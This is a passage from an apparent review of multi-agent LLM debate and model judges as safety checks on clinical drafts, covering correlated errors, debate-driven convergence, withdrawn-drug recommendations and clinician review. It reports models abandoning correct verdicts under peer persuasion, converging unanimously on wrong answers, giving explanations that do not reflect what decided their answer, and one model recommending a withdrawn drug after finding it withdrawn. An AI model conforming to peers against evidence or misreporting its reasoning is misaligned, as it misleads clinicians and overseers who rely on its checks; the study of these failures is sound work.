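Adding judges helps most when they do not discuss the case. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge each debate several times and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy by four points, and three votes were enough. In *SLMJURY*, the best panel of three judges scored 89.61% by voting, while the best single judge scored 89.55%. The gain was small because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

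Laddha and colleagues found that discussion between judges made their verdicts worse. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then read and criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds, and the majority decided if they never agreed. Three copies of Qwen3 4B scored 87.0% after discussion, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone, and three copies of Phi-4-mini dropped by a similar amount. The best of the main panels of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member.

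Part of that larger loss may come from giving weaker judges a vote, but persuasion also did harm. When the Qwen judges disagreed at the start, wrong arguments led a judge to abandon the right verdict in 35–40% of cases, even though every judge had the reference answer in its prompt. Judges of a medical draft have no answer key, so they may abandon correct verdicts even more often when the others disagree.

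## Errors that defender, attacker and judge share

Even a judge that weighs every argument correctly will approve a dangerous draft if nobody mentions the danger. Debate can only bring out what at least one participant knows or can find. If the defender, attacker and judge all lack a fact or share a false belief, their agreement will look like confirmation.

Training is one source of shared errors. Developers train their models on much of the same published text, so a misconception common in that text can end up in all of them. When one underlying model plays every role, the overlap is nearly complete, because new instructions do not give a model new knowledge. Models can also share outdated knowledge. If a guideline changes after training ends, the draft may recommend the old treatment, and the attacker will have learned that it is correct.

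Images and records can also lead all the participants into the same error. Copies of one model process an X-ray in the same way, so if the defender mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, the attacker will probably make the same mistake. In the chest-pain case, suppose the nurse had entered the right arm's pressure twice and written "heavy" where the patient said "tearing". Every participant would then read a record that looked like an ordinary heart attack. A tool that checks quotations would not help, since each quotation would match the record. Someone would have to ask the patient again and measure the pressure in the left arm.

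### How much three opinions are worth

A simple formula gives the value of three opinions when their errors overlap. Let r be the correlation between the agents' correctness, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The effective number of independent voters is then

n = 3 / (1 + 2r)

The formula comes from scoring each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If each score has variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n, and the average of three scores with correlation r has variance v(1 + 2r)/3. The two are equal when n = 3/(1 + 2r).

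For example, suppose three agents each decide whether a draft is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time.

| How the errors overlap | r | Effective voters | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 3 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Coincide in half the cases | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.4% | 5.05% |
| Always coincide | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the agents in effect share a single answer in half the cases and answer independently in the other half. The majority's error rate is therefore halfway between 2.8% and 10%.

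The last column matters more for safety. A hospital might ask a clinician to review only the drafts on which the agents disagree. Out of every 1,000 drafts, that rule would miss one misjudged draft if the agents were independent and about 50 if r were 0.5, even though the majority's error rate only slightly more than doubles.

In adversarial debate, the defender and the attacker argue assigned sides, so a designer can't tell from their arguments what either model would have answered on its own. To measure r, the designer would have to ask each model for its own answer before assigning the roles.

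### Shared mistakes across companies

Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

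In the first collection, two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. The fitted figures imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on their errors over 13 points more often than two average models. The most accurate models, which a hospital would want to use, are therefore the most likely to share their remaining mistakes.

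Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key rather than shared training, but the problem for a judge is the same. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) treats k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r as equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. When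 the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to check product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. For three agents, these correlations give about 1.5 and 1.8 effective voters, so mixing families would add about a third of a voter.

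Language models also share errors on medical questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. When they combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. If errors were independent, three models with the study's average accuracy of 73.5% would all be wrong on about 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option even less often.

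The dangerous errors clustered on a few questions. Radiologists had labelled the options that could lead to serious harm or delay, and on each of the 15 riskiest questions at least 18 of the 34 models chose one. On the worst question, 33 did, so a defender, an attacker and a judge drawn at random from those models would probably all have chosen a dangerous option.

When models all get a question wrong, their wrong answers may still differ, which gives them a disagreement to debate. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, a test on Chinese medical exams, six models all missed the same 16 questions. They gave the same wrong answer on only three of these and differed on the other 13, so a system that checked for disagreement would have flagged those 13.

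Newer, more accurate models also share errors. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 233 questions, of which they missed five, eight and nine respectively. The study's significance tests imply that GPT-5.1 shared four of its five errors with Claude and four with Gemini, so all three must have missed at least three of the same questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number missed by all three would be below 0.01. The study nevertheless concludes that their error patterns diverge significantly. Three questions in 233 is a small share, but a debate between the three models would be least able to catch these shared errors.

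### What the exchange adds

These correlations exist before the debate begins. *Who Convinced Whom?*, published in October 2026, measured how much a cooperative debate adds to them. Three copies of a model answered each question, then read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. In the independent-reflection control, the copies revised just as often without seeing each other's answers. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and requests that a model should or should not refuse.

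The accuracy comparisons include only questions with fixed answer options where every agent gave a readable answer. Counting unreadable first answers as errors would have raised debate's apparent gain over a vote to about three points.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus vote on first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous errors, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
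| Answer changes settled on reading, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Answer changes settled on reading, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

Unanimous errors rose by more than accuracy did for all three models, and Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and all three copies agreed on the wrong answer on 9.8%, so about nine in ten of the remaining errors were unanimous. Llama did worst on knowledge questions, the kind closest to medical exams. Its accuracy on them fell from 75.7% to 71.6%, and its unanimous error rate was 22.9% with debate and 11.0% with reflection.

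Most of this agreement formed around the answer that already had more votes. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When the original majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama both ended unanimous on that answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% under reflection. Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 of them to this kind of mutual reinforcement.

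The researchers then ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. On those where the copies initially disagreed, three debating copies ended up worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. In the formula, r rose to between 0.90 and 0.97 under debate but stayed between 0.21 and 0.38 under reflection. A hospital should therefore not count the debating copies' agreement as three opinions. The low number of effective voters is not harmful in itself, because three copies that have all accepted a sound argument are also fully correlated.

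The last two rows of the table come from a test of when a model changes its answer. The researchers took answers that had changed during a round, stopped the model after it had read the new message but before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer. With Qwen, 65.4% of the changes in debate had already happened at that point, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The gap remained when neutral filler text came before the forced answer, so the delay alone did not matter.

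For Qwen, the peers' reasons accounted for 69% of a message's influence and the bare answer accounted for the rest. But the model often decides before it writes its explanation, so a judge or clinician who reads "on reflection, the troponin changes my view" cannot assume that the troponin changed it.

All three models are small and open, with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and the study included no clinical test. The debaters were copies of one model, with no assigned sides and no judge. These effects may therefore be much larger or smaller in a medical system with an attacker and stronger models.

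Models from different companies can converge just as quickly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven judges from seven providers decided whether computer programs were correct. After the judges read each other's verdicts and reasons once, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. At least one judge had dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors before the exchange, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. When the judges were asked to reconsider without seeing each other's responses, unanimity rose about four-fifths as much. Much of the convergence therefore did not depend on peers.

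Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel. The experiment replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests on the program. Before debate, this corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 substitutions. After one round it changed none, although two majorities were still narrow enough for one vote to overturn. After the second round, none were. The benefit was tiny even before debate and involved only two programs, but it is still a good reason to look up the drug or repeat the measurement before the models debate.

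### Drugs that are no longer allowed

The defender, attacker and judge can all make the error of recommending a withdrawn drug. *Trust but Verify* drew its 103 questions from DrugBank, a drug database. In each question, the most plausible answer was a drug that regulators had since withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the strongest caution in US labelling. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 over cardiovascular risks. Working alone, five open models picked the outdated answer 77% to 97% of the time.

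The researchers then had each model play five agents. One sorts incoming questions, another handles ordinary conversation, and the other three work on the treatment. A clinical agent proposes a drug, an extractor picks out the names of the drug and the condition, and an adversarial auditor decides whether the drug is still allowed. If it is not, the clinical agent tries again, up to three times, or declines to recommend anything.

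With this system, the models picked the outdated answer 26% to 34% of the time. The study's main error rate, which also includes other unverified recommendations, fell from 90–99% to 36–41%, a relative fall of 57% to 64%, which is larger than the 53% given in the abstract. Malfunctions may have caused some of the remaining errors, since 14% to 26% of the calls to the agents did not work as intended.

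The auditor's access to a live web search best explains the improvement. The auditor has the same outdated training as the clinical agent, so without the search it would probably have approved rofecoxib too. The search supplied a fact that none of the roles had. This fits what Wang, Wang and Yang found earlier: a devil's-advocate instruction overturned no unanimous answers until the system also retrieved medical texts.

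The experiment did not separate the effect of the search from the effect of the roles, because it included neither an auditor without search nor a single model that searched and then checked its own answer. The researchers also tried a few questions on ChatGPT and Gemini models with browsing on, and these still chose withdrawn drugs. One model recommended a drug even after finding that it had been withdrawn. These are isolated examples, and a multiple-choice format pushes a model to pick something, but they suggest that a system needs a step that blocks such answers as well as a search. A single reviewer with a search tool and the power to block answers could provide that step without a debate.

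The results also provide little evidence about false alarms. Judging by the scores, the system refused to answer 59% to 64% of the questions. Refusing all of them would have produced an error rate of zero, because the test included no questions whose expected answer was a safe drug. Even for the drugs in the test, refusal is not always right, since a boxed warning does not take a drug off the market.

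### Different models, separate sources and current guidance

Using different models is worthwhile but helps only to a limited extent. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 73.5% of 49 healthcare studies with a model as judge used a GPT model. It points out that a GPT judge will give high scores to errors that GPT models systematically miss, and it recommends choosing a judge from another family. For riskier uses, it recommends starting with a panel from two families, measuring how far their errors overlap on clinical cases, and adding families only while the overlap keeps falling. The correlation of 0.34 between families in *SynthAVE* suggests that adding families would soon bring a hospital little benefit.

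Current guidance can correct an error that all the models share if the system finds the right passage. In the study by Wind and colleagues, clinicians who knew the correct answers wrote a short explanation for each question. With these explanations, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and answers that could cause serious harm fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. Adding one distracting sentence raised the rate of harmful answers to 3.5%. When software instead retrieved passages from a radiology reference site, the rate was 9.6%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved with the clinicians' explanations. Retrieval did not reduce unanimous errors in the groups of three, which were 6.5% with retrieval and 5.9% without.

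Models that use the same source can also make the same errors. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 questions, giving every model the same evidence report for each question. On average, the share of models with the right answer rose from 74% to 81%. But on 11 questions the models agreed more strongly on a wrong answer, and in the worst case the share that was right fell by 74 percentage points. In a comparison using 15 of the models, retrieved passages alone increased agreement but did not clearly improve accuracy. Accuracy improved when the system also organised the evidence into a structured report.

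Maiga and colleagues and the BLUEmed system give the defender and the attacker separate sources, so that if one source is out of date, the other may expose it. This helps less when both sources follow the same guideline, because they will then repeat the same mistake. No experiment described here compares a debate with separate sources to the same debate with a shared one. For a question such as whether a drug is still on the market, one current regulatory database is probably better than two general websites.

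### A human reader

A physician is a more independent check on a model than another model is, because physicians tend to make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with models from five companies on 2,133 written cases. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician who were both wrong. Most of the models were better than the average physician overall, but individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed, and groups of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%.

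The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones miss fewer diagnoses, and the cases they still miss may be harder for physicians too. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. The model missed four cases that most of the senior physicians and most of the less experienced ones also missed. After the physicians saw the model's answers, three such cases remained. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites similar evidence from breast screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

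A clinician's independence also depends on answering before the model does. The trial in Pakistan showed how much a model's wrong advice can lower physicians' accuracy, and a clinician's answer can also influence the model. In an analysis of 58 cases cited by Amoei and colleagues, when the model answered after the clinician, its list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the model answered first, its list did so in 3%.

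Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital measure the overlap between clinicians' and the model's errors on its own cases before it adopts a model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis without seeing the model's, and reviewers would count how often both were wrong. In their invented example, the clinicians err in 9.5% of 1,000 cases, the model errs in 7.5%, and both err in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce.

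That ratio sounds worse than it is, because the example's figures correspond to a correlation of only about 0.10, far below the correlations between models. At that level, the clinician and the model together are worth about 1.8 independent voters. The suggested limit, an overlap of no more than 1.2 times the chance level, is also very hard to demonstrate. A clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could review 20,000 cases each time a developer updated the model, so a looser limit or an audit pooled across several hospitals would be more practical.

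## Acting on the result: accept, revise or call a clinician

After the judge rules, a hospital can release the outputs that passed, have a model rewrite the ones that failed, or send the failures to a clinician. A debate that is good enough for one use may do harm in another, because a different kind of mistake is most serious in each.

### What each use costs

In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are seriously wrong. The debate flags 40 of these and 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so about 30% of its 135 flags are right. The other 865 outputs pass, including 10 that are seriously wrong.

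If the hospital releases every output that passes, the more serious mistake is missing an error, because nobody checks the output again. The share of wrong outputs falls from 5% to about 1.2%, or one in 87, but staff may read an output less carefully if they know it has passed a check.

Automatic rewriting can make false alarms harmful, because it asks the model to change something that was right. Suppose the model repairs 30 of the 40 real errors flagged and spoils 19 of the 95 correct outputs flagged, or one in five. The hospital is left with 39 errors: 10 missed, 10 not repaired and 19 new. If the model spoiled a third of the 95, the total would be about 52, more than the 50 errors the hospital would have had without the check. In the second version of the chest-pain case, such a rewrite would remove heparin that the man needs.

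Wang, Wang and Yang challenged unanimous answers with retrieved texts, which would have overturned about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. This gives some reason for concern about rewriting answers automatically. Automatic rewriting is easier to defend where software can check the revision, such as a dose calculated from a patient's weight.

If a clinician reviews every flagged output, most false alarms waste time but don't lead to a wrong answer. The 135 reviews, or 3.4 for each error caught, take more than 11 hours at five minutes each, and they delay some correct treatments. Clinicians also make mistakes. If they settle nine in ten flagged outputs correctly, 4 of the 40 errors survive and 9 or 10 correct outputs become wrong, which leaves about 24 errors in total, including those that were never flagged.

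These figures change quickly when errors are rarer. The next table keeps every rate the same and varies only the number of wrong drafts.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Flagged | Flags that are right | Errors missed | Errors left after automatic rewriting | Errors left after clinician review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 | 39 | 24 |
| 20 | 114 | 14% | 4 | 28 | 15 |
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 | 24 | 13 |

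With 10 wrong drafts in 1,000, rewriting more than doubles the number of errors. At these rates, rewriting helps only if more than about 3.2% of drafts are wrong. Even clinician review does slight harm in the last row, because clinicians wrongly change a tenth of the 99 correct outputs they see. A hospital that switches to a more accurate model should therefore recalculate whether its old check is still worth running.

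The table counts every error equally, which a hospital should not do. An unnecessary scan usually does much less harm than a missed dissection, so a check can be worthwhile even if it creates more errors than it removes.

### Does disagreement find the wrong answers?

A hospital might save clinicians' time by sending them only the cases on which models disagree. The useful comparison is between the answers the models gave before anyone assigned them a side to argue. This method would miss cases where all the models give the same wrong answer, and the measured results suggest that disagreement is only a moderate guide to other errors.

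*Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) compared diagnoses from two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3. When the two agreed, they were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another. Skipping review whenever they agreed would have meant accepting about 9 wrong diagnoses per 100 agreements on the first dataset and 22 on the second.

Agreement was also unreliable in *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), which used disagreement between two small models to choose reports for clinicians to check. The models gave the same wrong answer in 14.0% of cases. The software that compared their answers also sometimes treated two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement.

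Asking one model the same question repeatedly is cheaper than a debate but seems to be a worse check. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put clinical decisions to 12 models ten times each. For 11 of the models, the typical case produced the same recommendation every time, while the typical disagreement among physicians was equivalent to about a 72–28 split. The models also did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians most, so a consistent answer does not show that a case is easy.

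A model's own uncertainty does not add much either. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026), a model extracted findings about the heart's arteries from written reports. Its uncertainty was high for 62.7% of its wrong extractions and 48.5% of its correct ones. The published counts imply that about 13% of the uncertain extractions were wrong, compared with 8% of the confident ones. A clinician who checked only the uncertain half would catch 63% of the errors, while checking a random half would catch 50%.

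The same study compared findings from two kinds of scan of the same arteries. They conflicted for 29.0% of 1,641 vessels, but the model's uncertainty was no higher for those vessels than for the others. A model can therefore have low uncertainty about what a report states even when another test contradicts the report.

Using a second model to assess the first may work better. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer. On school mathematics, this was a better guide to which questions to send elsewhere than the first model's own uncertainty in 14 of 15 comparisons. The second model only has to read the answer once, so a hospital should try this before running several rounds of debate, although the test did not cover medical questions.

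Debate-like procedures can also make confidence scores more realistic. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, assigned specialist roles and had each specialist check its own consistency. This reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 49% to 74% on medical questions chosen because models disagreed about them. Most of the reduction came from the self-checking, while the specialist roles mainly helped rank right answers above wrong ones. Martinez leaves open whether the scores are good enough to decide which cases go to a clinician.

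Letting the models make that decision looks risky. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that experts judged to have too little evidence, even though the prompt allowed them to abstain. One model abstained more often, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with enough evidence. Models also apply different standards. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models the same incomplete evidence, and pairs of them disagreed in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases about whether to decide, ask for more information or defer to a clinician.

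Combining models with fixed rules has produced the most encouraging result. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote of model judges caught 87% of the faults, a rule-based checker 71%, and the two together 97%. The rules can catch a missed step even when the final result is correct. In 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark had accepted, the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a combined check will raise more false alarms than either part alone unless both flag the same correct outputs.

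Disagreement is therefore more useful for prioritizing outputs for clinician review than for exempting them from it. A hospital should also review a random sample of the accepted outputs. In the example with 10 errors among 865 accepted outputs, a reviewer would have to read about 220 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### What clinicians do with a model's objection

Clinicians who see a model's view after giving their own usually improve, though they also ignore much good advice. The trial most like a debate is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), in which seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. In one arm, each physician answered first, then received the model's own assessment and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticism of both.

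Scores in that arm rose from 75% to 82%. On the part of the test covering the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians' scores improved in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The baseline was the same physicians' first answers, so a second look without the model might have produced some of the gain. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from the 82%. Both groups took 10 to 12 minutes a case, and the trial did not time physicians working without AI.

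*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model and a separate control group. Of 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, 53 saw GPT-5's suggestions after answering. They had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without AI, and took no longer. Participants corrected their answers in 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

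That last figure, one in 69, probably understates how often wrong advice misleads people, because the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at the start, including those where GPT-5 agreed. The group with AI also started from only 25.4%, well below the control group's score. Participants who knew that help was coming may have tried less hard at first, which would inflate the number of corrections.

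A fracture-detection program, which is not a language model, had a less favourable balance of helpful to harmful changes. According to *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, the program led trainee doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%.

None of these trials compared arguments for and against a diagnosis with a plain second opinion, so they cannot show that a counterargument persuades clinicians more often when it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an explanation to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy in its data on expert dermatologists, which suggests that reasons may add little.

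Simply telling a clinician that the model has no answer can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. An AI model estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, the system hid its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions where it had something to hide:

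| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The message prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken it to mean that the condition was unlikely, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it was neutral. Compared with working without AI, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

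A referral from a debate should therefore state what remains unresolved, rather than only request a review. For example, "Dissection not excluded, left arm pressure 38 mmHg lower" gives the physician something to act on. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a message like this, so a hospital would need to check that it avoids the effect they found.

The three trials that used prepared cases also provide almost no evidence about alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings after too many false ones, because no participant saw more than ten cases. A doctor who receives 107 flags, eight of them correct, may behave very differently by the end of the month.

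### Asking the clinician first

Clinicians and models can also contribute without trying to persuade each other. In a study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians often knew the diagnosis when a model missed it. The researchers used a formula to combine lists of diagnoses that physicians and models had made independently. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers then weighted each list by how accurate its source had been on other cases.

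Adding a single physician to any one model, or even to all five combined, improved the diagnoses. For a group of physicians, adding the best model helped more than adding another physician. Combining diagnoses helps because the errors differ, so correct diagnoses collect points from several lists while wrong ones tend to be scattered. Zöller and colleagues consider their gains an upper limit, because editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value. They did not examine whether the combined diagnoses would lead to better treatment.

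Berger and colleagues studied a simpler procedure that needs no weights. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. They simulated this with more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, four of them medical. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

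People rarely change their minds. When they had first disagreed with a correct AI answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such disagreements.

For a safety check, though, the cases where the AI is wrong matter most, and in those cases the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than showing people the advice. People who had a right answer kept it against wrong advice 80% of the time, whereas the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that cares mainly about catching a model's rare dangerous errors could therefore choose the wrong method by looking at average accuracy.

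It also takes much more human work, because a person has to answer every case and a second person was needed for 22% to 49% of them. In the example of 1,000 outputs, that means at least 1,220 human judgements, compared with 135 reviews after a debate. This may be reasonable for cancer screening, where two people often read each image already, but not for every clinical note. Microsoft's planned hospital test of MAI-DxO will collect physicians' assessments independently, so it could show how often physicians and MAI-DxO disagree on ordinary patients.

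### What the transcript is worth as a record

A transcript can show a clinician what the debaters disputed, but few clinicians will have time to find it in the raw text. In *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians, one of them a vet, tried a system in which models debate rare diseases. All eight struggled to follow which model had concluded what, and on what evidence. Seven thought disagreement between the models was valuable but hard to find. One pointed out that in a real meeting a dissenter interrupts, while in the transcript the conflicting views were in neighbouring paragraphs.

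The researchers then built a display that links each claim to the patient's data and lists unresolved conflicts separately. Twelve people with clinical backgrounds, many of them early in their careers, tried both the display and a plain transcript. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to see why the models disagreed at 5.58 with the display and 3.25 with the transcript. They rated mental demand at 3.83 with the display and 5.42 with the transcript. Their confidence in the diagnosis barely changed. The study did not report whether their diagnoses were more accurate, so it does not yet show that inspecting a debate this way protects patients.

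A more basic problem is that models can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of three agents that all correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One correctly explains that it blocks the receptors through which a nerve slows the heart. Another says it stimulates the heart as adrenaline does. The third says it blocks the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, an action that would slow the heart further. Checking only whether the agents agree would miss these two mistakes, which could matter for the next drug.

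To find out how common this is, Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer medical questions, read each other's answers and revise once. They did not assign the copies sides. Software then compared the reasoning of the copies that had chosen the majority answer.

| | MedQA, before debate | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before | MedThink-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched steps that contradict each other | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
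| Similarity of reasoning (1 = identical) | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Debate removed visible contradictions but made the models' reasoning slightly less alike, and accuracy did not change. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. On their overall measure of alignment, the effect was negligible on MedQA and small on MedThink-Bench, which has more answer options. It was large when they repeated the MedThink-Bench test with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions.

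Among the 50 correct MedQA answers with the least similar reasoning after debate, 23 involved different but compatible arguments and only two involved contradictory facts. Different arguments can be reassuring. If one model suspects a dissection because of the tearing pain and another because of the arm pressures, the diagnosis has two kinds of support. In 11 of the 50, a copy of the model had adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning, which is a more serious problem.

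The drop in contradictions is also uncertain. After debate, 15.2% of the MedQA questions had no majority answer, up from 0.4%, and the comparison excludes them. If all of them were counted as full of contradictions, debate would have increased contradictions. On MedThink-Bench, the debaters' reasoning covered 8.6 percentage points fewer of the experts' key points than independent answers did, which is stronger evidence against relying on the transcript.

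Wang and Yang's remedy is to make each agent state a claim, name the medical fact behind it, and explicitly agree with, dispute or extend another agent's claim. This raised the similarity score to about 0.91 on both tests. It also made conflicts easier to see, with contradictory facts appearing in 12 of the 50 least similar MedQA cases, compared with two under ordinary debate. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower with Qwen and 6.0 points lower with Llama, though these differences could be due to chance. In a medical record, a visible contradiction is better than a summary that hides the disagreement, because a clinician can look up which claim is right.

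*Who Convinced Whom?* found that a model's change of answer is often determined before it writes any explanation, so even a well-organised transcript may not show what determined the answer. A hospital should keep the original draft, each model's answer before the debate, the quoted evidence and the clinician's decision, so that a later reviewer can see what changed and check it against the patient's record.

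### What the law asks of human review

The law gives hospitals and developers another reason to keep evidence that a clinician can check. The European AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses, as Berger and colleagues note. Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must enable the person in charge to understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, and override or ignore its output. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Neither law requires a clinician to check every output.
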